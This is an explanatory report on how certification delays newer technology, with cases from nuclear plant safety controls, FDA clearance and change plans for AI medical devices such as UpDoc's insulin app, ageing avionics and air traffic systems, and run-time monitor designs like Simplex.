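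The concern was serious because a backup loses much of its value if it needs the same output devices as the main system. The NRC still accepted the module, after years of questions. It reasoned that the tests had made a shared defect much less likely, that self-checks would alert operators to a failure, and that operators could still control the plant by other means, some of them outside the control room. This falls short of proving that the module can't fail.

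Approval came before the evidence was complete. The new system hadn't finished its factory tests, and its hardware tests had left 68 anomalies and 51 differences between the tested and final equipment to resolve. Constellation must complete further tests for earthquakes, environmental conditions and electromagnetic interference before it restarts the first reactor with the new system. It plans to install the equipment during refuelling shutdowns. Its July 2026 filing suggests that this work was still ahead.

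The budget has also grown, from $92 million in the original plan to $167 million, according to Constellation. If the federal award is still $50 million, it covers about 30% of the total. Schumacher (2024), in *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project*, gave illustrative figures of $70 million to $120 million for both reactors and 12 to 15 years to recover the cost. With the same savings, recovering $167 million would take about 17 years or more. The licences run until 2044 and 2049 (World Nuclear News, *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project*), so without outside money the older reactor might barely recover its share of the cost.

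### Plants that went digital earlier

Other countries adopted digital protection systems sooner. France began using them in new reactors in the mid-1980s, and Britain's Sizewell B started up with one in 1995. A supplier table in Nuclear Engineering International lists Teleperm XS at plants in Switzerland, Sweden, Germany, Hungary, Spain and China, and Common Q at three plants in South Korea. Some of these plants may use the platforms only for jobs other than protection, such as controlling turbines. By the time Duke finished at Oconee, according to the magazine, Areva counted 16 countries that had licensed Teleperm XS and nearly 80 reactors that had installed or ordered it.

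So regulators in many countries had judged digital protection systems safe enough, and American operators could have bought one that was already in use. This doesn't show that digital systems fail less often than analog ones. Areva reported that the first two digital systems at Oconee had run without issues, but Areva had supplied them, and neither had run for more than about two years.

Even a perfect international record would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose 80 reactors had each needed one trip a year for ten years, and all 800 trips had worked. By the rule of three, this would show with 95% confidence only that the systems failed on fewer than about one in 270 demands. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trips without a failure. The plants also run different programs on the shared platform, so a success at one is only partial evidence about another.

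Oconee's control system, which runs the reactor from minute to minute, provides clearer evidence. Duke replaced the analog version with a digital one in 1998, more than a decade before it could replace the protection system. The trade magazine POWER reports that failed components in the old version had commonly caused two reactor trips a year, and that equipment failures in the new one had caused none. The old control system therefore made the plant rely on its protection system more often. This is one plant's experience, and it doesn't prove that digital protection would be equally successful, but it shows that keeping old equipment can itself reduce safety.

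Comparisons between countries are also a little unfair to the US, because many of the early digital systems abroad went into new reactors, whose builders had no approved analog system they could use instead. Most US reactors date from before 1990, so their owners had to justify replacing a system that worked. The NRC has also accepted digital protection in new designs, including Westinghouse's AP1000, the source of Limerick's interface module.

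### How much of the lag was chosen

One plausible explanation for the long use of analog controls is that engineers understand how they behave. A protection system mostly compares numbers with limits and counts votes, which relays do well. A relay has only a few ways to fail, and technicians can test for all of them. Limerick's interface module shows how much harder it is to rule out hidden defects in even a small digital device. Hunton and his colleagues want to replace the old systems, but they write that the systems have performed "admirably".

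Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre that worked on the Limerick project, gives the other explanation. *Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Pilot Upgrade* (Hunton, England and colleagues, 2023) states that regulatory barriers "largely precluded" modernizing the most important safety systems. It adds that analog technology, labour-intensive ways of working and financial pressure forced several plants to close early and put many more at risk. Old equipment needs frequent manual tests, and parts and specialists for it are increasingly hard to find.

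The report's authors had an interest in the outcome. The laboratory runs a programme to modernize reactors, and five of the seven authors worked for Constellation. The effect of analog controls on closures is also hard to separate from that of cheap natural gas, which was pushing down electricity prices in the same years. A plant with modern controls might have closed too. It is reasonable to think that analog controls made some struggling plants more expensive to run, but much less certain that they decided whether any particular plant survived.

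The claim about regulation is stronger because operators' behaviour supports it. The NRC spokesman quoted in POWER said many plants had at least partly upgraded their controls, including some important for safety. Duke modernized Oconee's control system 12 years before it had permission to modernize the plant's protection system. If operators had preferred analog equipment for its own sake, they would probably have kept it in both systems.

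The NRC approved four digital platforms in 2000, but only Oconee completed a full conversion in the next 25 years. If missing evidence about the platforms had been the main obstacle, more plants should have upgraded soon after the approvals. The remaining obstacle was the cost and uncertainty of proving each plant's design, which combined missing evidence with imposed lag. Regulators had good reason to ask about common-cause failure, but an owner couldn't tell in advance how much evidence would satisfy them.

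US reactors are therefore a poor example of a sector that willingly gives up better technology for assurance. Regulators cared about the evidence, but many of the companies using the old equipment wanted to replace it. Limerick's new system won't fully close the gap with current technology, since the NRC first approved its platform in 2000. If other plants follow Limerick within a few years, fear of going first probably caused much of the delay.

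## How medical devices are approved and changed

New technology reaches American hospitals much faster than it reaches American nuclear reactors. By mid-2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, had authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, according to *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress. Most were for radiology, cardiology and neurology. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, puts the total above 1,600 by September.

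Changing a device that is already on sale can be harder than launching a new one. The FDA reviews a specific version of a device for a specific use, and a maker that wants to change either may need another review.

### Routes to market

The FDA sorts devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most Class I devices need no review before they go on sale. The others mainly take one of three routes:

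| Route | Which devices use it | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly Class II | The device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market |
| De Novo classification | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | The device is reasonably safe and effective under controls that the FDA sets for its type |
| Premarket approval | Class III | The device is safe and effective on its own evidence, including clinical evidence |

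Most AI devices have taken the 510(k) route, named after a section of US law. The maker picks an earlier device, called the predicate, and must show that the new one is substantially equivalent to it. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the maker must also show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety questions and that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

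The FDA may have cleared the predicate by comparing it with an older device, so devices form long chains. In its clearance letters, such as FDA (2025), the agency traces these chains back to devices sold before 28 May 1976, when the current law took effect, or to devices it has since moved to a lower-risk class.

This gives old products a different role than in aviation or nuclear power. An old medical device can help a newer one reach the market, even a competitor's, while the evidence for an old flight computer mainly helps its maker keep selling that computer.

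### Whether equivalence shows safety

A device can be equivalent to its predicate without being safe, since the predicate may not have been safe either. The US Supreme Court made this point in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), when it ruled that 510(k) clearance didn't protect the maker of a pacemaker part from a patient's lawsuit.

Small losses can also add up along a chain of predicates. Suppose the first program of its kind finds 90% of tumours, and reviewers treat a drop of up to two percentage points as equivalent. The fifth program after it could find only 80%, even though each was judged equivalent to its predicate. The FDA can prevent this by setting a fixed minimum detection rate.

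Critics also object that clearance rarely requires evidence from patients. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and journals for studies of every AI device authorised by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Researchers had evaluated just three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Lunde blames the reliance on predicates, weak financial incentives and the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals.

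For most of these devices, nobody has shown that patients end up healthier. Those figures don't show that the devices are harmful, though. It would also be odd to demand a mortality trial for software that measures the heart on a scan, since developers can compare its measurements with those of experts.

Recalls are more direct evidence of faults. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study that linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. A recall may only mean a software fix, and these figures include no comparison with devices that faced stricter review. Still, so many early recalls suggest that the reviews missed problems that soon appeared in ordinary use.

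Harrison.ai, a company that makes radiology software, asked the FDA to exempt several types of AI product from 510(k) review. The Radiological Society of North America objected that the exemption would let a company with one earlier clearance sell entirely new products without review. The FDA refused the request on 1 April 2026.

Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the FDA looked at every device it had cleared over several years under one product code for radiology AI software. The agency had put every submission on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the submissions came from companies that already had a similar product on the market. The review therefore forces makers to improve their evidence, although this doesn't show that the evidence is good enough when a device is cleared.

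The petition also argued that radiologists would notice if a product got worse, because they look at the same images. The FDA answered that a radiologist often can't tell whether the software is right about a mammogram without a biopsy. The same difficulty weakens claims that a product is "proven in use".

### Why a new version may need a new review

The Congressional Research Service explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. This approach suits a hip implant or a surgical clamp, whose design is fixed before manufacture. As with avionics software, the test results apply only to the version tested.

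Manufacturers can make some changes to a cleared device without a new 510(k) submission. They need one for a major change in the device's intended use, or for any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The FDA warns in its clearance letters that selling a device with such a change without a new submission breaks federal law. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual & Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the FDA sent a warning letter to a company over unauthorised software changes to a patient-monitoring device.

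This was awkward for machine learning because developers improve a model mainly by training it on more data. Retraining can change every weight in the model, and a better average score can hide new mistakes. Suppose the old version finds 90 of 100 cancers in a test. The new version finds seven that the old one missed but misses five that the old one found. Its score rises to 92, but five patients would have been safer with the old version. If those five all had the same rare type of tumour, doctors would want to know before they installed the update.

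Makers therefore sold "locked" models, which don't learn or adapt in use. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on the market used locked models. A locked model is frozen until its maker releases an update.

A locked model can become less accurate when conditions at a hospital change. For example, a new scanner may produce sharper images, or a clinic may begin to treat older patients. Engineers call this drift, and it is a change in the operating profile like the one that led to the Ariane 5 failure. Retraining might fix it, but could also require another review.

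### Approving changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan is a list of changes that the regulator approves in advance, with the tests each must pass. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress gave it a clear legal basis in 2022. A maker that follows its plan can release the planned changes without a new submission. Changes outside the plan follow the ordinary rules.

For example, the developers of Fibresolve, an AI program that helps doctors diagnose a form of lung scarring, retrained its locked machine-learning model under a plan that had been in place since the original De Novo authorisation. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly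 rules out). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. The developers also had to compare the two versions on subgroups of patients, which would help catch hidden losses like the one in the cancer example.

Other plans cover software that doesn't learn at all. Glucommander recommends insulin doses to hospital staff by applying fixed rules to a patient's blood glucose and other measurements. For its latest clearance, its maker, Glytec, used an earlier version of Glucommander as the predicate. It wanted to update the security controls and add a change plan. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the product lists seven planned changes. All seven have to pass tests of the new function and regression tests, which check that the old functions still work. Most need further tests that suit the particular change:

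| Planned change to Glucommander | Further tests |
|---|---|
| Adjust doses for nutrition | Run on past patients' records; blinded review by experts |
| Allow for insulin still active from earlier doses | Run on past patients' records; usability tests |
| Widen the target range for intravenous treatment | Blinded review by experts |
| Modernise the user interface | Usability tests; accessibility audit |
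| Add a mobile interface | Usability tests; security tests |

The first two changes alter how the program calculates doses, so a change plan can cover even a device's most critical function. Glytec can use past records to compare the new calculation with the old one before it affects anyone, but it can't fully determine from them what would have happened to a patient given a different dose.

Few AI devices have such plans. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 devices, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and said that the barriers to using the plans remained unidentified.

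Use of predetermined change control plans may be rising. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Carey reports that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, so roughly one in 12 had a plan. The two counts may use slightly different definitions of a device, but it is clear that most devices cleared that year had no plan.

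The low uptake is weak evidence that makers are content with frozen versions. If repeat reviews were the main obstacle to updates, more companies should have used this way to avoid them. But final guidance for AI devices came only in December 2024, and a maker has to predict its future changes and design tests for them before it has sold anything. Some companies may also find a new 510(k) easy enough.

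Outsiders can't easily judge the plans that do exist. Dabek and colleagues found that the public documents for 72% of them covered all four elements they looked for: the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, an assessment of their effects and a way to notify users. The radiology review found no public summary that committed a maker to continuous monitoring or stated how far performance could fall before the maker had to retrain the model. A plan may therefore let a company fix drift quickly without ensuring that anyone detects it.

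### UpDoc's insulin software

UpDoc is an app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Users can talk or type to it about their blood glucose, meals, symptoms and insulin. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the application. In June 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced clearance for what it called the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models.

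FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc explains that a separate part of the software, not the language model, calculates the dosing instructions from settings that a clinician enters. These settings are the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets, the rule for adjusting the dose, and what the app should do about low or high glucose and related symptoms.

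In an invented example, a clinician starts a patient on 20 units and tells the app to add two units if the average of three morning readings is above 130 milligrams per decilitre. The patient reports 125, 130 and 115. The average is about 123, so the dose stays at 20 units. The calculation is deterministic, meaning that the same readings and settings always produce the same answer.

A conversational system could still cause an error by passing on the wrong number. If it interpreted "one fifteen" as "one fifty", the average would be 135, and the patient would get 22 units instead of 20. Too much insulin can push blood glucose dangerously low. The calculation would be correct for the number it was given, just as MCAS followed its requirements on the 737 MAX.

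Limits on the calculation reduce the harm from such mistakes. UpDoc can't change a dose by more than 20% at a time unless the clinician sets a different limit. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an earlier system from the company Hygieia that also calculates insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. Patients typed their data into d-Nav or linked a glucose meter, and UpDoc added speech and chat. The FDA regulates both products as drug-dose calculators, under a rule written for lung-function calculators. The rule is a poor guide to the risks of a conversational system, but it could still cover one whose regulated function was to calculate a dose.

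UpDoc's evidence for the review consisted of software tests, a risk analysis, security work and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. It didn't include a clinical study. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get FDA clearance, traces UpDoc to a randomised trial of a voice-based insulin system at Stanford. That trial may be a reason to expect the general approach to work, but it ended in 2022 and doesn't validate the product that the FDA cleared three years later.

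The decision summary also never mentions a language model, only a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" with no model name or version. As late as June 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA didn't appear to have authorised any device using generative AI. When UpDoc made its announcement two weeks later, Innolitics couldn't tell whether it referred to the December clearance or a newer one. The law firm Steptoe later identified it as the December clearance in *The Weekly Inference*.

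So the clearance is weak evidence that the FDA has found a way to establish that a language model is safe. Reviewers may have examined the model in nonpublic documents, but the public record supports only the conclusion that the FDA accepted a conversational product whose doses came from rules set by clinicians.

### What UpDoc can change

UpDoc's clearance came with a change plan that allows the company to add newly approved insulins, translate the app, redesign its screens and accept data from new sources. The company may also change default settings, such as how many glucose readings go into an average. Every change has to pass all of its automated tests, and data from a new source must exactly match what the patient would have entered by hand.

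The plan requires the dosing logic to stay deterministic and the core clinical decisions to stay the same. It still allows new features in the dosing software, such as support for counting carbohydrates, which UpDoc's own summary describes as extensions within the cleared logic. Which changes are allowed depends partly on what counts as "core", and a change to an average can affect a dose even if the rule that uses it stays the same.

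UpDoc's clearance covers a particular version and use, and the changes described in its plan. It doesn't cover type 1 diabetes, and the company would have to consider whether it needed another review before using the same conversation software to manage blood-pressure drugs. Within those limits, the company can improve the software around the dosing rules while keeping the rules themselves simple.

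UpDoc's design is a better example of chosen lag than most of the old controls in US reactors. A company starting in the 2020s could have tried to build a model that chose the insulin dose, but UpDoc used a fixed calculation. Innolitics thinks this narrow design is probably why the product could use the 510(k) route instead of De Novo. UpDoc may have wanted a quicker clearance as much as a safer product, and nobody has shown that a language model would choose better doses. Even so, UpDoc accepted a less flexible method for one task because the evidence was easier to produce.

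If a medical device relies on another company's language model, a change to that model may alter how the device behaves even though its seller has done nothing. Innolitics cites reports from 2024 that UpDoc used models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-4. UpDoc's published plan allows new ways to enter data but doesn't mention replacing a language model, so outsiders can't tell whether the company could replace one without another review.

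The FDA has begun to ask how it should handle such cases. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026), which sets no policy. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), one proposal is to retest the complete device after a model changes, against the same standards as before. Another would let model developers give the FDA confidential information about their models, including commitments to warn device makers about updates.

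The agency also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could catch drift and unannounced model changes that a single review can't. But the first patients would bear more of the risk, and monitoring works only if people can recognise a bad answer. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that FDA guidance already allows a similar trade for other devices, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to make it.

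## What old technology costs to keep, and who pays

An owner who keeps an approved version avoids a new review but still needs spare parts, working tools and people who understand the system. All of these get scarcer with time, so the system can cost more every year even if it works exactly as it did on its first day.

### Why the cost rises

One of the few public measurements of these costs comes from Limerick, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant that is replacing its analog safety controls. In *Safety-Related Instrumentation & Control Pilot Upgrade*, Hunton, England and colleagues (2020) found that the material costs of one old system there were rising by more than 20% a year, compared with the 3% to 5% they considered typical for the industry. A cost that rises 20% a year doubles in about four years and reaches about six times its original level in ten, while one that rises 4% a year grows by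 about half in ten years.

Ageing components at one plant were failing more often, and each replacement cost more. Staff spent longer looking for parts, and the few remaining suppliers could charge higher prices. The plant had reduced maintenance labour, but the price of materials cancelled out the savings. This was only one system, and the researchers were helping to justify its replacement, so other systems may cost less to maintain as they age.

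Manufacturers stop making parts for safety-critical industries because those industries buy too few of them. *Aging Avionics in Military Aircraft* (2001), a National Research Council study of the US Air Force, describes how chipmakers turned to fast-growing commercial markets and military orders became too small to fill cheaply. It estimates that an electronic technology usually stays available for about five years, or ten at most, but military aircraft often fly for decades.

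Owners of old systems can also lose knowledge of how they work. The National Research Council reported that maintenance staff were falling behind in software skills as younger engineers left for better-paid jobs. At Limerick, specialists in the old controls found it hard to separate what the system had to do from how it happened to do it. Several supposed requirements turned out to be the original designers' choices. An owner who can't tell the two apart may pay for a replacement that copies features it doesn't need.

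Old programming languages cause similar trouble. Military Embedded Systems' *Migrating safety-critical software in military and aerospace systems* (2011) describes avionics programs written in Ada and JOVIAL, older languages that newly assigned engineers often have to learn before they can work on the code. Translating such a program into a newer language reopens its certification, much as changing the compiler does, and the translated program may no longer fit in the old computer's memory.

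### Replacing parts that nobody makes

When a manufacturer announces that it will stop making a part, an owner can buy enough spares to last for the equipment's remaining life. Suppose a utility has 500 identical circuit boards, 2% of them fail each year, and it wants to run them for another 20 years. It will need about 500 × 0.02 × 20 = 200 spares, and buying 225 would allow for somewhat more failures than expected. At $1,000 each, they would cost $225,000. But if ageing doubles the failure rate, the stock will run out in about 11 years.

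The buyer also needs the money for all the parts at the start. The Air Force ordered new radars for its F-15 fighters in 1997 but, because of funding gaps, didn't expect to install the last one until 2009. The National Research Council warned that some parts would almost certainly be obsolete by then unless the manufacturer received enough money to buy them all in the first years.

Another option is to buy from companies that specialise in discontinued chips. They acquire the original maker's leftover stock and designs, and some restart production under licence. If nobody has the design, engineers can emulate the chip. They use its specification and surviving samples to work out how it responds to each signal, then build a modern chip with the same connections, voltages and timing. They have to test the replacement in the original equipment, because the surrounding circuits may depend on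 undocumented behaviour.

The last option is to redesign the equipment around parts that are still on sale. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a US military agency that deals with obsolete electronics, published average engineering costs for these remedies around 2001:

| Remedy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|
| Chip from a specialist maker | $47,000 |
| Emulated chip | $68,000 |
| Minor redesign | $111,000 |
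| Major redesign | $410,000 |

Emulating one chip costs far less than a major redesign, but emulating seven chips on the same board would cost $476,000. Managers still tend to fix one part at a time. The National Research Council found that a custom fix was the cheapest choice for a manager with a single year's budget, even if it would be harder to maintain later. A redesign might also save money in a different budget, and the law restricted moving money between budgets.

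The council recommended planned replacement instead, with small upgrades every two or three years and modules that engineers could change without disturbing the rest of the aircraft. Retesting was a major obstacle, because certification tests had traditionally made up nearly 40% of software development costs. Even new aircraft needed such upgrades. The F-22 fighter was due to go through four rounds of new avionics before the first production aircraft was finished.

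In 2000, Air Force officials estimated that they needed another $250–275 million a year to deal with ageing avionics, or roughly $500 million in today's money. Limerick's $167 million upgrade is a more recent example of planned replacement. Its designers chose platforms that could later take over from other obsolete systems, so the next replacements should be cheaper.

Airlines managed the problem better than the Air Force, according to the council. The airlines compared the cost of unreliable equipment and spares with the cost of an upgrade, and replaced the equipment when the savings justified it. The Air Force could not make that comparison because its data were too scattered.

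### Neglect in US air traffic control

The FAA, which certifies aircraft, also runs US air traffic control. In 2023 it rated 51 of its 138 air traffic systems unsustainable and another 54 potentially unsustainable, mainly because of shortages of spare parts or money. *Air Traffic Control Modernization*, a 2024 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, gives examples. Most of the 1,257 systems that guide aircraft on their final approach were more than 25 years old, and the manufacturer no longer supported the most common equipment. Replacement antennas for some radar beacons were no longer available.

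The FAA still has this equipment because of failed replacement efforts and neglect, not because of its safety evidence. It has been trying to replace the system since 1982, when it expected to spend about $10 billion and see the full benefits by the late 1990s. By 1995, the cost estimate had reached $36 billion. A later programme, NextGen, was supposed to finish in 2025, but by late 2023 the FAA didn't expect to complete it before 2030. GAO blames the earlier failures on underestimated complexity, unrealistic budgets, weak oversight of contractors and poor control of requirements.

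The latest attempt began in 2025, with $12.5 billion from Congress. According to GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026), the FAA had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 old copper lines with fibre-optic cable by May 2026. It plans to finish the first phase by December 2028, but it has no dates for the second, which will replace the software that tracks aircraft. The auditors found no reliable estimate of the total cost. They also found 11,389 project schedules that nobody had combined, so different teams could arrive at the same site without a plan to limit disruption.

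Other parts have barely started. Aviation Week's *FAA Radar System Upgrade Schedule Slips Two Months* (2026) reports that 1.6% of the new radar installations were complete and that the target date had moved to September 2028. *FAA to finally phase out floppy disks from air traffic control systems* (Phillips, 2026) reports that hundreds of facilities still use floppy disks for weather and other critical information, and that the FAA needs two more years to replace them.

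Replacing old technology has its own risks. On 13 November 2026, the FAA stopped flights across the country for nearly five hours, the longest nationwide halt since the attacks of September 2001. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that technicians tried and failed to install a router in Arkansas in October, then returned in November and went ahead even though a flaw in the fibre line made the router hard to configure. The router sent out a flood of messages that made radar and communications unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic.

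President Trump blamed the ground stop on an "ancient" system, but *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the contractor, L3Harris, blamed two incompatible types of router. Both explanations are partly right, because the new router flooded the network and older parts of it couldn't handle the load. L3Harris had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting traffic, but this one failure grounded flights across the country. The longer old and new equipment have to work together, the more chances there are for such a failure.

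Estimates of how much money air traffic control needs have varied widely. ABC News' *Duffy asked for $50B for air traffic control after ground stop* (2026) reports that the head of the FAA told Congress in September that he needed about $10 billion more. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for $30 billion later that month, and for $50 billion on the night of the ground stop. The requests cover different things, and the largest includes control towers and other buildings, but such large changes make it hard to tell how much decades of delay have cost.

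### Security holes in hospital devices

An unchanged device that is connected to a network can become less safe even if every part still works, because attackers keep finding new ways in. In 2022, the FBI warned that medical devices often stay in use for 10 to 30 years, while support for their software may end much sooner. It cited research that found known critical vulnerabilities in 53% of connected hospital devices. That figure came from a company that sells security products, and it includes equipment that isn't medical.

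The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows what can happen when hospitals don't install patches. The attackers used malicious software to lock computers and demand payment. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 health service trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The health service counted 1,220 infected pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of the total. In *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, Ghafur and colleagues (2019) put the value of lost hospital activity at £5.9 million and found no increase in deaths.

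Certification wasn't the main cause. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. In the US, the FDA doesn't usually need to review a change to a medical device that only strengthens its security. But the manufacturer still has to test the patch, and it may have stopped supporting the device or gone out of business.

For the riskiest devices, a patch can endanger patients. In August 2017, the FDA approved a security update for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers in the US. In earlier updates, 0.003% of devices had stopped working completely. At that rate, updating every pacemaker would disable about 14. The FDA knew of no patient harmed by an attack through the flaw that the update addressed, so doctors had to weigh the small, known risk of device failure against a risk of attack that nobody could measure.

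A law that took effect in 2023 requires makers of new internet-capable medical devices to show the FDA how they will find and fix vulnerabilities. It does little for the older devices already in hospitals.

### Who bears the cost

Whether anyone will keep paying for older technology depends partly on how many people share the cost. Suppose the safety evidence for a new flight computer costs $50 million and the supplier sells 1,000 of them, one per aircraft, which adds $50,000 to the price of each aircraft. If each aircraft carries 200,000 passengers a year for 20 years, that is just over one cent per passenger. A supplier with the same $50 million cost that sold only 20 computers, for spacecraft, would have to recover $2.5 million from each.

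Taxpayers often pay directly to keep older technology in space and defence, where governments are the main customers. Hospitals buy medical devices and recover the cost from patients, insurers or public health budgets. Neglected air traffic equipment also causes delays for passengers, who had no part in the decisions that led to them.

Whether electricity customers pay for a nuclear plant's old controls depends on how the plant's electricity is priced. Where a state regulates prices, a utility can ask permission to recover the cost through customers' bills. Limerick sells electricity in a competitive market, so it can't simply raise its price. Hunton and colleagues explain that nuclear plant owners work out what they can afford to spend from the market price. If the cost of old equipment keeps rising, the owner earns less and may eventually close the plant. Federal taxpayers are helping pay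 for Limerick's upgrade.

### Rules that bind every competitor

A company that pays for safety evidence could lose sales to one that doesn't. Suppose two suppliers make similar flight computers, and only one spends $50 million on safety evidence. The other could charge $50,000 less per aircraft. Airlines couldn't easily tell from experience which computer was safer, because catastrophic failures are so rare that years of safe flying prove little. The careful supplier might then have to cut its safety spending to survive.

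Certification removes that advantage, because no airline can legally carry passengers in an aircraft without the required approval. Foreign manufacturers also need FAA approval before US airlines can fly their aircraft. Every supplier can therefore include the cost of the evidence needed for approval in its price.

This protection applies only among competitors bound by the same rules. Customers can still switch to a technology the rules don't cover if it does the same job for less. Nuclear plants, for example, compete with gas plants, which don't need reactor protection systems or the evidence for them.

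Companies that aren't candid when seeking approval can also be held liable. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS, the software involved in the two 737 MAX crashes. Most of the money was compensation for airlines. But a company can lose no more than it owns, so lawsuits may not deter a small or failing one. Insurance helps because insurers can charge for risk in advance. Aircraft policies also commonly require a valid airworthiness certificate.

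US nuclear law gives plant owners a reason to care about each other's safety. If the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, every reactor owner has to contribute. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor. The law also caps the industry's total liability, which leaves the public exposed to the cost of a very large accident.

Courts can also reward stronger evidence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that, unlike 510(k) clearance, premarket approval (the FDA's strictest review) protects manufacturers from many lawsuits under state law. Patients injured by a device approved this way may therefore have to bear more of the cost themselves.

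These rules require evidence, but none of them requires anyone to stay with old technology. A company that produces the evidence for a newer product can sell that product and win customers. Certification therefore delays newer technology only while the evidence for it is missing or too expensive. A similar rule for AI would support models trained without reinforcement learning only until developers could produce the same evidence for models trained with it.

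### Whether certification delays safer products

Critics argue that certification protects established companies and keeps better products off the market. The arithmetic partly supports this. A newcomer that expects to sell 100 flight computers has to recover $500,000 from each to cover the cost of certification evidence, ten times as much as a rival that sells 1,000. Companies can also profit from obsolescence. The National Research Council found niche businesses that were thriving on the Air Force's obsolete parts and did not want the problem solved.

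Some of the best evidence on delay comes from medical devices. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern found that the FDA took 7.2 months, or 34%, longer to approve the first high-risk device of a new type than to approve later ones. She estimated that a delay of this length could add 7% or more to the cost of bringing such a device to market. Small companies were less likely to be first, as one would expect if they found the delay harder to afford.

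Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and that they fell substantially once the FDA published clear guidelines. Much of the delay seems to have come from uncertainty about what evidence the agency wanted, not from examining unfamiliar technology, which might have justified the extra time. Nuclear operators faced the same uncertainty over digital controls. Hunton and colleagues report that cost overruns and delays at Oconee, the first US plant to convert, were still discouraging other owners two decades later.

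Faster approval also carries risks. Hwang and colleagues (2016), in the *BMJ*, followed 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices approved in the European Union, where makers generally needed less clinical evidence than in the US. Of the devices approved first in Europe, 27% later had safety alerts or recalls, compared with 14% of those approved first in the US. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the devices, the rate was nearly three times as high for the European group. The study didn't count patients who benefited from getting a good device sooner, so it can't show which system saved more lives. Regulators could avoid some of this trade-off by stating in advance what evidence they will accept, which would shorten the wait without reducing the testing.

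## Pairing a simple certified component with a newer one

Owners can sometimes use an approved old system and a better new one together. Engineers can let a new component do the work before anyone has proved it safe, provided that a simpler one watches it and can take over. This simpler component, called a run-time monitor, is well checked and overrides the complex one at set limits. Only the monitor and its fallback then need the strongest evidence. The savings could be large, because *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that assuring a level A avionics system typically costs more than developing it.

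### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the principle in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation for a committee that Sha chaired, describes his Simplex architecture as a way to combine two algorithms and get the safety of one with the features of the other. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical machines and for updating software while a machine was running. It has three parts:

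- The advanced controller does the work. It performs well, but nobody has shown that it is safe.
- The safe controller is simple enough to verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that it doesn't have to do the same job, as long as it can keep the machine safe or bring it back to safety.
- The decision module applies a rule for switching between them. Engineers have to design this rule afresh for each kind of machine.

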